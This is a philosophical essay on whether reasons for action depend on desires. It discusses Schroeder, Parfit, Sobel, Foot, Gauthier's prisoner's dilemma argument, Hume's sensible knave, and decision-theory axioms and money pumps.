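The opposite objection is that desires can be silly or evil. Schroeder describes an imaginary Cousin Lucille who wants to be a successful axe-murderer, and an Aunt Margaret who wants to recreate a photograph from a Martha Stewart catalogue on Mars. Lucille will need to sharpen her axe and watch her victims, and Margaret will need to build a spacecraft in her back garden. Most people would say that neither has any reason to do these things.

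Schroeder answers that both have reasons, but very poor ones. He thinks this sounds false because we normally mention reasons so that others will take them into account, so a listener assumes that the reason is worth thinking about. Almost every action has something trivial in its favour, so if a speaker says there is a reason without saying what it is, the listener will assume it is a good one.

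He tests this by claiming that you have a reason to eat your car, which sounds obviously false. The claim sounds a little less absurd once he gives the reason, which is that the car contains your recommended daily allowance of iron. He then adds that this is about as poor as reasons get, and that you would be irrational even to consider eating the car. As he predicted, the claim now seems tolerable.

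But the example may work because iron is good for people, and that does not help him, since a value-based theorist can also count this in favor of swallowing some. Suppose we say in the same way that sharpening the axe would help Lucille to murder people, and that this is an extremely poor reason to sharpen it. It still sounds false that she has a reason. Kiesewetter and Gertken's president seemed to have not even a weak reason to cure his headache with a missile, and Lucille's case is worse, because curing a headache at least removes something bad.

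Schroeder's reply also depends on his account of weight. If Lucille wants to be a murderer more than anything else, Proportionalism implies that she has a very strong reason to sharpen the axe, and that sharpening it may even be what she ought to do. So if Shackel is right about the account of weight, Schroeder loses his answer to both objections. Bedke adds that the theory allows some very strange reasons. The laws of nature would count as reasons for most of what we do, because they help to explain why our actions have their effects.

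### The man who turns on radios

Lucille's desire is immoral and Margaret's is extravagant, but we can at least imagine what they see in the things they want. In 1993 Warren Quinn described a man who sees nothing in what he does. He is disposed to turn on any radio he notices is off, though he doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else. Quinn could not see how this "bizarre functional state" gave the man even a weak reason to turn on radios.

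Many philosophers think that to desire something is just to be disposed to do what one believes will bring it about. On that view, the man desires to turn on radios, and a simple desire-based theory implies that he has a reason to turn them on. As Smithies and Weiss point out in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, he will go into a room because he believes there are radios inside, but not if he believes that someone has wired them to explosives, so his actions are not mere reflexes.

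Smithies and Weiss agree with Quinn that the man has no reason, and conclude that he has no desire either. They hold that a desire gives someone a reason only because it disposes them to *feel* attracted to something, or averse to its absence. The radio man feels neither. If he asked himself why he was turning on radios, he would find nothing to say for it, and he would have to watch his own behaviour to discover that he was disposed to do it. They argue that a person has a reason only if it would be rational for them to conclude, on reflection, that they have one. They apply this only to what it is rational to do given what one knows, so it does not conflict with the case of Nate, whose reason depends on a party he doesn't know about.

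Schroeder could also deny that the man has a desire. According to McPherson, Schroeder thinks that a desire directs a person's attention to certain considerations and makes them seem like reasons. Nothing about the radios seems like a reason to Quinn's man. Pineda-Oliva, however, argues in *Defending the motivational theory of desire* that the example does not refute the view that a desire is basically a disposition to bring something about.

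The best reply for desire-based theorists is that the man lacks the right kind of desire. But if he also feels attracted to the radios, it becomes harder to tell why he has a reason to turn them on. If doing so gives him a small thrill, a value-based theorist will say that the thrill is his reason. Smithies and Weiss have to say that the attraction would give him a reason even if he got no pleasure from turning the radios on.

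### Indifference to future agony

The objection from Katie's need relies on moral reasons, and some desire-based theorists are willing to give those up. Derek Parfit looked for a reason that nobody would give up. In *On What Matters* he imagines knowing that some future event will cause him a period of agony. Even after ideal deliberation, he has no desire to avoid it. His argument, which he considered decisive, runs as follows:

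1. He has a reason now to want to avoid the agony, and to try to avoid it if he can.
2. If all reasons depend on his present desires, or on those he would have after ideal deliberation, he has no such reason.
3. So not all reasons depend on such desires.

Parfit may not care now about his future agony, even if a state is agony only when the person in it wants it to stop. In *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism* ("subjectivism" is Parfit's and Sobel's word for desire-based theories), Sobel concedes that this is possible, since people who believe they are going to hell may not be moved by the thought. He also accepts that we have reason to avoid future agony, so he has to reject the second step.

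Parfit thinks that agony is bad because we intensely dislike the sensation, and that we have no reason to dislike it. But he denies that disliking is a kind of desire, because we can dislike only sensations we are having now, and because a dislike, unlike a desire, cannot be fulfilled. Sobel replies that these differences distinguish a dislike from the desire *not to be in a state one dislikes*, which may be only one kind of desire among several. He adds that it doesn't much matter whether we call a dislike a desire, because it is an attitude that we have no reason to hold but that gives us reasons, and desire-based theorists say that all reasons come from attitudes like that.

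The remaining problem is how an attitude that someone will have later can give them a reason now. Sobel proposes the Reasons Transfer Principle, on which, if you will later have a reason to get something, you now have a reason to help bring it about that you get it. He argues that desire-based theorists can treat this as part of deliberating well. They already require a rational person's preferences to be transitive, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Like transitivity, the transfer principle does not determine what anyone should care about in the first place. It gives someone reasons only if they come to care about something, at some point, for no reason.

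Michael Smith had argued, in a related proposal, that it is arbitrary to care about some of one's future pains and not others, such as those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit rejected this on the grounds that a preference is arbitrary only when nothing about its object gives us a reason for it, and that desire-based theorists cannot say this because they think no such reasons exist. Sobel thinks this reply begs the question, because if my later desire gives me a reason to want something now, then a fact about that thing, that I will want it, gives me a reason to want it. In *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, Smith holds that Parfit's arguments against desire-based theories are mistaken.

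Sobel notices that the transfer principle has an awkward consequence. Suppose a kind man knows that he will become vicious and want to torture people. The principle seems to give him a reason now to keep torture equipment. Sobel calls such cases difficult and sets them aside. He could limit the principle to later desires that the person does not oppose now. But then someone who despises his future self might have no reason to spare that self agony, and Parfit's objection would apply again.

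Sobel also replies that if Parfit insists a theory with this principle is not subjectivism, Sobel would give up the name and keep the theory. All reasons would still come from attitudes that we have no reason to have. Sobel's reply seems right. Parfit's argument refutes theories that count only present desires, but it does not show that anything is worth wanting independently of anyone's desires.

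*Subjective Prohibitions* (2010), a post on the blog *Philosophy, et cetera*, calls Parfit's argument persuasive but more ambitious than necessary, because it targets nihilists, who also deny that there is a reason to avoid agony, as much as desire-based theorists. The post recommends looking instead at which actions desire-based theories support. In its example, Bob is wondering whether to torture a puppy. If doing so would give Bob what he wants, the theory implies that he has some reason to do it. The transfer principle does not help here, because Bob's problem is not that he lacks a desire. Desire-based theorists must either accept the implication, as Schroeder does about Lucille, or explain why Bob's desire doesn't count.

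### Matters of taste

Sobel's positive case for desire-based theories rests on matters of taste. He first made it against Parfit and T. M. Scanlon in *Pain for Objectivists* (2005). In *The Case for Stance-Dependent Reasons* (2019), he gives these examples: Lila loves Lagavulin whisky, Taniquill prefers flannel pyjamas to cotton ones, and Pei Lin would rather be in a room painted eggshell blue than canary yellow. Each has a reason to choose what she prefers, and it would be odd to look for something that makes flannel the better choice for everyone. A friend advising Taniquill would need to know what she likes.

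Sobel's Modest Claim is that, at least sometimes, a person's favouring something helps to give them a reason to choose it, even though nothing about the thing requires them to favour it. He expected little resistance, but found that many leading philosophers deny it, including Scanlon, Smith and Roger Crisp.

One ground for denying that tastes give us reasons is that they are arbitrary. Lila might just as easily have preferred another whisky, and Smith doubts that such an accident could matter to what she should do. Sobel compares this with the argument in Plato's *Euthyphro* that an act cannot be wrong merely because the gods disapprove of it. That argument is convincing about torturing babies, because something about torture deserves disapproval whatever anyone's attitude is. No similar fact about whisky makes Lila's taste right or wrong, so we shouldn't expect the argument to apply to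 it.

Value-based theorists more often say that Lila's reason is the pleasure of drinking Lagavulin, just as they say that Ronnie's reason is his enjoyment of dancing. This seems to be their best explanation, but it is hard to reconcile with Parfit's account of agony. If a sensation is pleasant because we like it, and we have no reason to like it, then our reason to seek it still comes from an attitude we have no reason to hold. To avoid this conclusion, a value-based theorist would have to hold that some sensations are good to have however we feel about them, which Parfit did not believe.

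Sobel seems right about taste. But as he stresses, the Modest Claim is much weaker than a desire-based theory of all reasons. Someone who accepts the claim can still think that Katie's need is a reason for everyone. In *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy*, Kirwin describes a hybrid position of this kind as widely held among philosophers who believe in values that do not depend on us. Its main drawback is that it gives up Schroeder's hope of explaining every reason in the same way as Ronnie's.

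Other philosophers still hope to fit moral reasons into a broadly Humean theory. Strandberg (2024), in *Neo‐Humean rationality and two types of principles*, distinguishes deliberation, which starts from a person's actual desires, from the rational principle that the person uses in it. He argues that the principle explains why it is rational to have the resulting desire, so a moral reason could be independent of anyone's actual desires even though people reach it by reasoning from them. This proposal avoids Schroeder's difficulty about promotion, because it doesn't require that helping Katie serve whatever a person already wants. But if the principle leads everyone to the same moral desires wherever they start, then it explains what Schroeder used desires to explain, and the theory is closer to Kant's than to Hume's.

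## Whether moral requirements depend on an agent's ends

If Schroeder's attempt to give everyone moral reasons fails, desire-based theorists still have to say something about Liz, who doesn't care about morality or about anyone else's pain. Three claims about people like her are plausible, but they cannot all be true:

- Moral requirements give everyone reasons.
- An agent's reasons depend on her ends.
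- Some agents have no end that morality serves.

Suppose morality requires Liz to return a stranger's wallet, but returning it would serve none of her ends. If moral requirements always give people reasons to comply, she has a reason to return it. This contradicts the instrumentalist view that she has reason to do only what serves her ends.

Philosophers have rejected each of these claims. Value-based theorists deny that reasons depend on ends. Others hold that morality serves everyone. Korsgaard thinks that anyone who values anything must value humanity, and David Gauthier thinks that people benefit from accepting moral constraints. Philippa Foot once held a similar view. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) explains, she argued in 1959 that everyone needs the virtues much as they need working limbs, because people depend on one another to get almost anything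 they want. She later abandoned this view, partly because of "tight corners", in which someone would lose a great deal by acting justly.

By 1972 Foot had come to deny that moral requirements give everyone reasons. Error theorists deny this too, but they conclude that there are no moral requirements.

### Etiquette and the smoking room

In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), Foot began by distinguishing two uses of "should". If we tell a traveller that he should take a certain train, then learn that he isn't going where we thought, we have to take it back. But if we tell him that morally he should not lie, we don't take it back when he says that lying suits his plans. Many philosophers had treated this difference as evidence that moral requirements are categorical imperatives.

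Foot pointed out that rules of etiquette, like moral requirements, apply to people whatever they want. If an invitation is written in the third person, one should answer it in the third person, even if one thinks the rule is nonsense. A club secretary who tells a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room does not take it back when he learns that the member is resigning the next day. Yet hardly anyone thinks that these rules give everybody a reason to obey them, so a rule can apply to people whatever they want without having authority over them.

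In an earlier version of the paper, *In Defence of the Hypothetical Imperative* (1971), she put this as a dilemma. If every "should" of this kind gives people reasons, anyone can create reasons by making up silly rules. If only some do, we need an explanation of why the moral "should" is one of them. Simply asserting that moral considerations give reasons doesn't help, because a devotee of etiquette could say the same about manners.

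Foot thought that calling morality "inescapable" did not show that it gives people reasons to act whatever their ends. A man can avoid being a bad husband by not marrying, whereas not caring about honesty doesn't keep him from being dishonest. But not caring about manners doesn't keep him from being rude either. She suspected that strict teaching makes people feel that they *have to* be moral, and that there may be nothing more to it than the feeling, just as someone can feel that he is falling when he isn't.

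D. Z. Phillips objected in 1977 that nobody can resign from morality the way a member can resign from a club whose rules he dislikes. This is true, but Foot had already granted that moral criticism applies to people who want no part in morality. She denied only that morality must give such people a reason to act.

A better reply is that the word "should" doesn't create the reason in either case. If Solaika has a reason to wade into the pond, it is that a toddler is drowning, and this would be a reason even if nobody had ever stated a rule about it. Nothing comparable supports the rule about invitations. But this reply assumes that the toddler's danger is a reason even for someone who doesn't care about toddlers, which Foot denied. Her comparison shows that we can't establish morality's authority from the way people use "should", but it doesn't show that morality has no authority.

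Her argument for that relied on the view that people act irrationally only when they defeat their own purposes or act against their own interests. She hardly argued for this view. As the Encyclopedia notes, she also thought that people have reason to look after their own interests whatever they want. That is a problem for her, because if my interests can give me reasons that don't depend on my desires, it is not obvious why other people's interests can't.

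### Volunteers

Kant thought that someone who accepted only hypothetical imperatives could not be truly moral, because he would do the right thing only when it suited him. Foot traced this to Kant's belief that people who are not acting from duty always act for their own pleasure or happiness. If we drop that belief, we can imagine a man who simply wants other people to be well. His end is to help them, not to gain a reputation for charity, so it is no accident that his charitable acts help others.

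Honesty is harder to explain by an agent's ends, because no single end corresponds to it. But a man might want to live openly with his neighbours, and so refuse to lie even when a lie would do no harm. He need not feel like being honest every time. Similarly, someone who wants to be a respectable philosopher has to get up and work even on mornings when the thought of being one doesn't appeal to him.

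Kant would say that people who don't care about others have a duty to start caring. Foot replied that a moral person will agree that such people *morally* ought to care, but that this gives an amoral person no reason to do so. She said she had never found anyone who could explain the "ought" if it is supposed to be more than a moral one.

Foot thought we could live with this. She wrote that during the siege, the people of Leningrad were not troubled by the thought that only their fellow citizens' loyalty stood between them and the Germans, and that this loyalty might have been lacking. Moral people could likewise see themselves as volunteers joined together to fight injustice and cruelty. The example is a little awkward, since many of the city's defenders were conscripts. Still, she seems right that people can be devoted to a cause without believing that reason commands it, and that we can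 oppose those who don't join without calling them irrational.

### If nothing has the authority morality claims

J. L. Mackie and Richard Joyce agreed with Foot that nothing has the authority people attribute to morality, but they drew a more drastic conclusion. Mackie argued in 1977 that when people call an act wrong, they mean that there is an objective demand not to do it, which holds whatever anyone wants. He thought such demands would be utterly unlike anything else in the world, and that we have no good reason to believe in them. Joyce's argument, from 2001, is closer to Foot's concerns:

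1. If Liz morally ought to return the wallet, she ought to return it whatever she wants.
2. If she morally ought to return it, she has a reason to return it.
3. So if she morally ought to return it, she has a reason that doesn't depend on what she wants.
4. There are no such reasons.
5. So it is not true that she morally ought to return it.

The same argument applies to every moral requirement. Joyce didn't recommend that people stop talking about right and wrong, since he thought morality might be worth keeping as a useful fiction.

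Foot would reject the second step. Whether she or Joyce is right depends on how much of a concept we can give up before it no longer applies to anything. Scientists once thought atoms were indivisible, but they kept talking about atoms after learning to split them. When people stopped believing in magic, however, they concluded there had never been any witches. Joyce thinks moral requirements are like witches in this respect, so if nothing has the authority they are supposed to have, there are no moral requirements.

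Morality seems more like the atoms. If people came to agree with Foot, they could still distinguish cruel acts from kind ones, teach children the difference, and punish the cruel. They would give up only the claim that every cruel person has a reason to stop. Both views also depend on Joyce's fourth step. If Hampton is right that the means-end requirement is as hard to explain scientifically as a moral one, anyone who rejects moral authority because it is mysterious has the same reason to doubt the means-end requirement.

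### Seeing that one should apologise

John McDowell replied to Foot in 1978 by denying that moral reasons depend on desires. Bakhurst (2022), in *Categorical Moral Requirements*, explains the reply with a case in which I notice that my words have embarrassed someone and see this as a reason to apologise. On the Humean view, noticing the embarrassment can't move me unless I also have some desire, such as a desire not to hurt people. McDowell thought that seeing the embarrassment as a reason to apologise can be enough to move me. Once I am moved to apologise, we can say that I want to, but I want to *because* I see a reason to.

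In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) holds that a callous person misses something a considerate person sees, and that the two therefore differ in more than what they want. So he treats virtue as a kind of knowledge. But he didn't say that a person who lacks this knowledge must be irrational, so he could agree with Foot that immorality need not involve inconsistency.

McDowell also held that when virtue clearly requires something, it "silences" the considerations on the other side. *Virtuous Construal* illustrates the more usual view with a host who wants another slice of chocolate cake but would deprive her guests by taking it. She can think that the cake's deliciousness is a reason to take it, but that fairness to her guests outweighs this reason. On McDowell's view, its deliciousness gives her no reason at all in this situation. That is believable about cake but harder to believe when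 virtue requires someone to risk his life, because he surely has some reason to want to live. But McDowell's reply to Foot doesn't depend on silencing, because an outweighed reason to eat the cake would not make the host's reason to share it depend on a desire.

The dispute is about whether the callous man misses anything. Suppose he can describe the other person's embarrassment in detail and predict how long it will last, but sees no reason to apologise. A Humean will say he knows all the facts and just doesn't care, while McDowell will say he hasn't fully understood what embarrassment is like for the person who feels it. McDowell is convincing about how considerate people think, since they usually attend to the other person and not to an end of their own. But a Humean can accept that description, as Williams could, and still hold that such people see reasons because of what they care about.

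### Why Foot changed her mind

Foot later called her 1972 paper "notorious". In a conversation recorded in *The Grammar of Goodness* (Voorhoeve 2009), she said that news of the concentration camps had turned her towards moral philosophy in 1945. She wanted to be able to tell a Nazi, "we are right, and you are wrong". Her 1972 view let her say this, but not that the Nazi had any reason to stop. In a passage quoted in the forum post *Furthering Philippa Foot*, she accepted the charge that she had been "reintroducing subjectivity at the level of rationality".

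Foot told Voorhoeve that her friend Warren Quinn changed her mind by asking why practical rationality should matter so much if someone could behave despicably and still be fully rational. Philosophers had generally begun with a theory of rationality, such as getting as much as possible of what one wants, and then tried to show that moral action was rational by that standard. Foot came to think that a theory of rationality should have to meet a moral standard. One of her last papers discusses a farm boy from the Sudetenland who chose to die rather than serve in the SS. She wrote that if a theory makes his choice look irrational, that counts against the theory.

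Foot challenged Voorhoeve with the case of a young smoker who cares about being well dressed at forty but not about being healthy at forty. Most people would call this silly. But if the smoker has a reason to protect his health that doesn't depend on what he cares about, Foot saw no way to deny that people have the same kind of reason to be just and charitable. This is a strong challenge to her own earlier view that self-interest gives people reasons regardless of what they want. It has no force against instrumentalists who are willing to say that the smoker isn't irrational either.

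Foot based her new view on what members of a species need. An owl that can't see at night is defective, and so is a peacock without a bright tail, because he needs the tail to attract a mate. Human beings need courage and need to be able to trust one another. She concluded that a person who gives no weight to promises or to other people's suffering has a defect in his practical reason, just as someone who neglects the means to his ends does.

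But facts about the species don't seem to settle what anyone should do. Foot herself said that being unable to have children is a defect in a human being, but that choosing not to have them need not be a bad choice, since what is good for humans differs from what is good for plants and animals. That seems right, but it means we already need a view about which human needs give people reasons. Someone who thinks that other people's suffering gives him no reason to act is unlikely to change his mind if he is told that he is atypical of his species.

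### Gauthier's bargain

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier hoped to show that even people with no moral ends should accept moral constraints. Moore writes in *Gauthier's Contractarian Morality* that Gauthier began with rational agents who want to maximize their own utility and are indifferent to the interests of those they deal with.

Such agents face the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Anna and Ben agree to swap goods by leaving parcels for each other in different places, and will never meet again. Each can keep the agreement or leave an empty parcel. The first number is how good each outcome is for Anna, and the second is how good it is for Ben.

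| | Ben keeps the agreement | Ben breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna keeps the agreement** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Anna breaks it** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ben keeps the agreement, Anna gets 3 by breaking it and only 2 by keeping it. If he breaks it, she gets 1 by breaking it too and 0 by keeping it. Breaking it is better for her either way, and the same is true for Ben. So they both leave empty boxes and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by keeping the agreement.

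Gauthier calls people who reason like this straightforward maximisers. A constrained maximiser keeps a mutually beneficial agreement if she expects the other person to keep it, and breaks it if she expects to be cheated. If everyone could tell which kind everyone else was, two constrained maximisers would get 2 each. A straightforward maximiser would never get more than 1, because no constrained maximiser would trust him, so people would do better by being constrained.

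Jordan Howard Sobel's *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* sets this argument against a rival one, which Gauthier rejected, that straightforward maximisers do better even when everyone is transparent. Transparency is a problem for the rival argument because what other people do then depends on what Anna is like. The argument is tempting because cheating gives a better result whatever the other person does.

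Real people can only partly see through one another. Suppose half the people Anna meets are constrained maximisers. Let *p* be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that a constrained maximiser trusts a straightforward one and gets cheated. Otherwise both sides break the agreement and get 1. The average results are:

Constrained: ½(2*p* + (1 − *p*)) + ½(1 − *q*) = 1 + (*p* − *q*)/2

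Straightforward: ½(3*q* + (1 − *q*)) + ½ = 1 + *q*

Constrained maximisers do better than straightforward ones only if *p* is more than three times *q*. If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, constrained maximisers average 1.3 and straightforward ones 1.2. If *q* rises to 0.3, the straightforward ones do better, averaging 1.3 against 1.25. If only one person in ten is constrained, *p* has to be more than eleven times *q*. So Gauthier's argument works for people who live among others who are mostly trustworthy and good at spotting cheats. It gives a good liar, or someone surrounded by cheats, no reason to be constrained.

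Even when people benefit from being disposed to constrain their pursuit of their own utility, it may not be rational for them to act on that disposition. Once Ben has left his parcel, Anna would still do better to leave an empty box. Gauthier held that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Parfit gave a good counterexample, in which a man threatened by a robber takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational so that threats won't work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence is still irrational. By 2013 Gauthier himself had stopped describing moral agents as people who constrain their pursuit of their own utility.

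The most serious problem is that the bargain leaves out animals, people who will live centuries from now, and those too severely disabled ever to help or harm a constrained maximiser. She keeps agreements because she gains from other people's cooperation, and she gains nothing from these groups. Gauthier accepted that they fall outside a morality of this kind. But cruelty to the helpless is among the clearest examples of wrongdoing, and a theory that cannot explain why it is wrong explains at best why people who are useful to each other should deal fairly.

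### The sensible knave

In the conclusion of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume asked whether everyone who cares about his own happiness does best by practising every moral duty. He found most virtues easy to recommend this way. For instance, people call drinking excessive only because it harms the drinker, and vanity is enough to make anyone want good manners. He found honesty harder to recommend, and imagined a "sensible knave" who agrees that it is usually the best policy, and so generally follows the rule but profits from the exceptions.

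Suppose Hume's knave looks after the savings of an old man who has a failing memory and no relatives. The knave could take the money and nobody would ever know. Hume admitted that if a man thinks the knave's reasoning needs an answer, it will be hard to find one that convinces him. He said that honest people recoil from treachery and value their peace of mind, but this gives the knave no reason to be honest unless he shares their feelings. Hume added that knaves often get overconfident and are caught, but this only gives the knave a reason to be more careful.

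Hume also thought that everyone has at least a spark of benevolence, enough to make them prefer what helps mankind "where every thing else is equal". If so, even the knave has some end that morality serves, and perhaps a slight reason to leave the money alone, though everything else is not equal when he stands to gain a fortune.

Gauthier would warn the knave that people may see through him. But the old man can't, and the knave can keep his word to everyone who might. Perhaps few people can be honest so selectively without giving themselves away. That gives most of us a good reason not to try, but not a knave who has managed it for years. Means-end reasoning can therefore support much ordinary honesty, but it can't show that everyone has sufficient reason to be honest whenever morality requires it.

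### Calling the knave irrational

If we call the knave irrational and mean that his attitudes conflict, we are wrong. If we mean that he is ignoring a reason, we may be right, but it is not clear that this adds anything to calling him unjust. Scanlon thought that when we call a husband inconsiderate, we are already saying that he ignores reasons his wife's feelings give him. On Foot's 1972 view, the knave can be thoroughly unjust and have no reason to stop, so saying that he has one adds that the old man's loss counts against taking the money when the knave is deciding what to do, not only when we are judging him.

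"Irrational" is a poor word for the knave, because it suggests that he is confused. When Voorhoeve questioned the point of calling a cool, calculating amoralist irrational, Foot agreed that it might not be quite the right word, though she still thought that such a man fails to recognise a reason. Someone who agrees with her can say that about the knave, and someone who doesn't can still say that he robbed a man who trusted him, which most people would think a more serious criticism than calling him irrational.

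## Decision theory and its neutrality about ends

It is hard to show that Hume's sensible knave is irrational, because his preferences may be perfectly consistent. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice when outcomes are uncertain, defines this consistency exactly. Many economists treat it as the theory of rational choice, and on its usual interpretation it places no restrictions on what people want.

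Lionel Robbins (1932) gave economists their best-known statement of neutrality about ends. He rejected earlier writers' definition of economics as the study of the causes of material welfare, because a man alone on an island who divides his day between work and leisure has an economic problem even though leisure is not material. He instead defined economics as the study of how people who have several ends, and care about some more than others, use scarce means that have alternative uses. Waging war has an economic aspect because it takes goods away from other uses. DBx (2023), in *Quotation of the Day*, quotes Robbins's remark that "the ends may be noble or they may be base", and comments that a well-trained economist will find the point almost trite.

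Robbins proposed a division of labour, not a theory of rationality. An economist can leave the assessment of ends to other people without denying that some ends are irrational. *Ethics and the Science of Economics* (2011) criticises even this modest proposal, arguing that Robbins was less neutral than he appeared because he managed to ignore ends only by concentrating on how to minimise costs.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster distinguished thin and broad theories of rationality. A thin theory requires only that a person's beliefs be consistent, that her desires be consistent, and that her action fit both. A broad theory also requires the beliefs and desires themselves to be rational. The fox in the fable cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If he really has stopped wanting them, a thin theorist can find nothing wrong with him, but a broad theorist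 can criticise the way he lost the desire. According to Mongin's *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy* (1991), Elster usually began from the thin theory and departed from it in deliberately limited ways.

### The axioms and the theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the thin theory its most influential mathematical form in 1944. They considered preferences among lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known chances. Write A ≼ B if the agent finds B at least as good as A, and A ∼ B if she finds them equally good. Write {pA, (1 − p)C} for a lottery that yields A with chance p and C otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out their four conditions, or axioms:

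- **Completeness:** The agent can compare any two options. For any A and B, either A ≼ B or B ≼ A.
- **Transitivity:** If she finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, she finds C at least as good as A. If A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C.
- **Continuity:** If B comes between A and C in her ranking, she finds some lottery between A and C exactly as good as B. If A ≼ B ≼ C, then for some p from 0 to 1, {pA, (1 − p)C} ∼ B.
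- **Independence:** If she finds B at least as good as A, she still does so when we mix each with the same chance of the same third thing. If A ≼ B, then for any C and any p, {pA, (1 − p)C} ≼ {pB, (1 − p)C}.

Continuity can look wrong when one of the outcomes is death. Many people think they would refuse any gamble that risked their lives for ten dollars. Yet they would cross the street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though there is a tiny chance that a car will kill them.

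Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if we can give each outcome a number, called its utility, so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. To find the expected utility of a lottery, we multiply the utility of each outcome by its chance and add up the results:

EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If the function u describes someone's preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive number a and any number b. So it is meaningless to say that she gets twice as much utility from one outcome as from another, or more utility than somebody else gets.

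The utilities in the theorem only describe an agent's existing preferences. The theorem does not show that people want a thing called utility, or that they make calculations before they act. Agents with very different ends, such as a saint and a miser, can both maximise expected utility.

In 1954 Leonard Savage extended the result to cases where the agent isn't told the probabilities. A walker deciding whether to take an umbrella, for example, has to judge for herself how likely it is to rain. Savage showed that if her preferences among possible acts satisfy his axioms, we can work out from them both how likely she thinks rain is and how much she wants to stay dry. If she would rather bet on rain than on dry weather for the same prize, she must think rain more likely. The axioms require her beliefs to be coherent, but she can satisfy them without having good evidence for any of those beliefs.

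### The physician and the poisoner

Suppose Kant's physician, who wants to cure his patient, ranks full recovery first, a recovery that leaves the man weak second, and death last. We can set the utility of full recovery at 1 and of death at 0. To find the utility of weakness, we ask him what chance of full recovery, with death as the alternative, would be exactly as good as certain weakness. If he says 0.8, weakness has a utility of 0.8.

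The physician has two drugs. The mild one is certain to leave the man alive but weak, so its expected utility is 0.8. The strong one has a 0.7 chance of curing him completely and a 0.3 chance of killing him, so its expected utility is (0.7 × 1) + (0.3 × 0) = 0.7. The physician should use the mild drug.

The poisoner has the same two drugs and wants the man dead. He assigns a utility of 1 to death, 0 to full recovery and, say, 0.2 to weakness.

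| | Death | Weakness | Full recovery | Mild drug | Strong drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Physician** | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| **Poisoner** | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The poisoner should use the strong drug, and his preferences satisfy all four axioms. His utilities are the physician's subtracted from 1, so his preferences are the reverse of the physician's. If any set of preferences satisfies the axioms, the reversed set does too, so for every consistent benevolent person there could be an equally consistent malevolent one.

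An instrumentalist will think decision theory is right to be neutral about ends, but its axioms don't settle whether a poisoner has a reason to put the drug away.

### Are consistent people good at taking means?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that expected utility theory seems to contain two pieces of advice: to have consistent preferences and to prefer the means to your ends. The theorems make these look equivalent, but it may be possible to be consistent without preferring the means to your ends.

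Suppose the physician wants his patients to recover but always prefers the drug he thinks more likely to kill. Considered on their own, his preferences among drugs can be perfectly consistent, since they are the same as the poisoner's. As the economist Amartya Sen observed in 1987, someone who did the exact opposite of what would achieve his aims could be perfectly consistent but would hardly be rational.

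Whether we can describe such a physician depends on what preferences are. Buchak's *Decision Theory* traces philosophers' interest in the subject to two questions: how people ought to act, and what their actions reveal about their minds. Economists who start from the second question often identify preferences with dispositions to choose. In *Ethics out of Economics*, Broome (1999) adopts such a definition for convenience, so that a person prefers A to B if she would choose A over B. This makes completeness easy to satisfy, because anyone who has to choose will choose something. But it also implies that the physician wants his patients dead. Korsgaard raised the same difficulty about Hume's view of ends.

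Most philosophers think instead that a preference is a judgement that one option is better than another. Such judgements normally explain people's choices, but people can choose against them. On this view, the physician's ranking can include his preferences about recovery and death as well as those about drugs. He then violates independence, because he prefers recovery to death but prefers a smaller chance of recovery to a larger one. So the axioms do include advice about means, provided we can tell what a person wants without inferring it from the means he chooses.

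### The professor and the dean

People often defend transitivity by arguing that those who violate it defeat their own ends. In an example from Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a professor negotiating with a dean prefers contract A to contract B, because A is more prestigious and pays only slightly less. She also prefers B to C, and C to A. She starts with A, and the dean charges her $20 for each change of contract.

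1. She prefers C to A, so she pays $20 to swap A for C.
2. She prefers B to C, so she pays $20 to swap C for B.
3. She prefers A to B, so she pays $20 to swap B for A.

She now has the contract she started with but is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the process. Philosophers call such a person a money pump.

The story assumes that the professor would rather keep her money. If she did not care about it, or enjoyed haggling enough, she would have lost nothing that mattered to her. The dean could charge her something other than money, but only something she wants. Each of her preferences must also be strong enough that she would still make the trade after counting the fee.

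She could escape this particular trap by looking ahead. If she sees that three swaps will leave her where she began, she can refuse the first. But Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, argue that foresight does not protect people with cyclic preferences. Imagine that the dean will make up to three offers, and that the negotiation ends as soon as the professor accepts one:

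1. She may pay $20 to keep A.
2. If she refuses, she may swap A for B at no charge.
3. If she refuses that too, she may swap A for C at no charge.

If she refused all three offers, she would keep A and all her money. But she reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take C because she prefers it to A. Refusing B at the second offer would therefore leave her with C, and she prefers B to C, so she would take B. Refusing to pay at the first offer would therefore leave her with B. She would rather have A and be $20 poorer, so she pays the $20 to keep her contract.

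Reasoning like this usually assumes, implausibly, that the professor would choose rationally and trust herself to keep doing so even at points she could reach only by having acted irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz reply that this worry does not arise when, as here, the reasoning always recommends a move that ends the negotiation. The professor could still escape if she resolved at the start to refuse every offer and stuck to it. But when the dean offered her C, she would have to turn down something she preferred.

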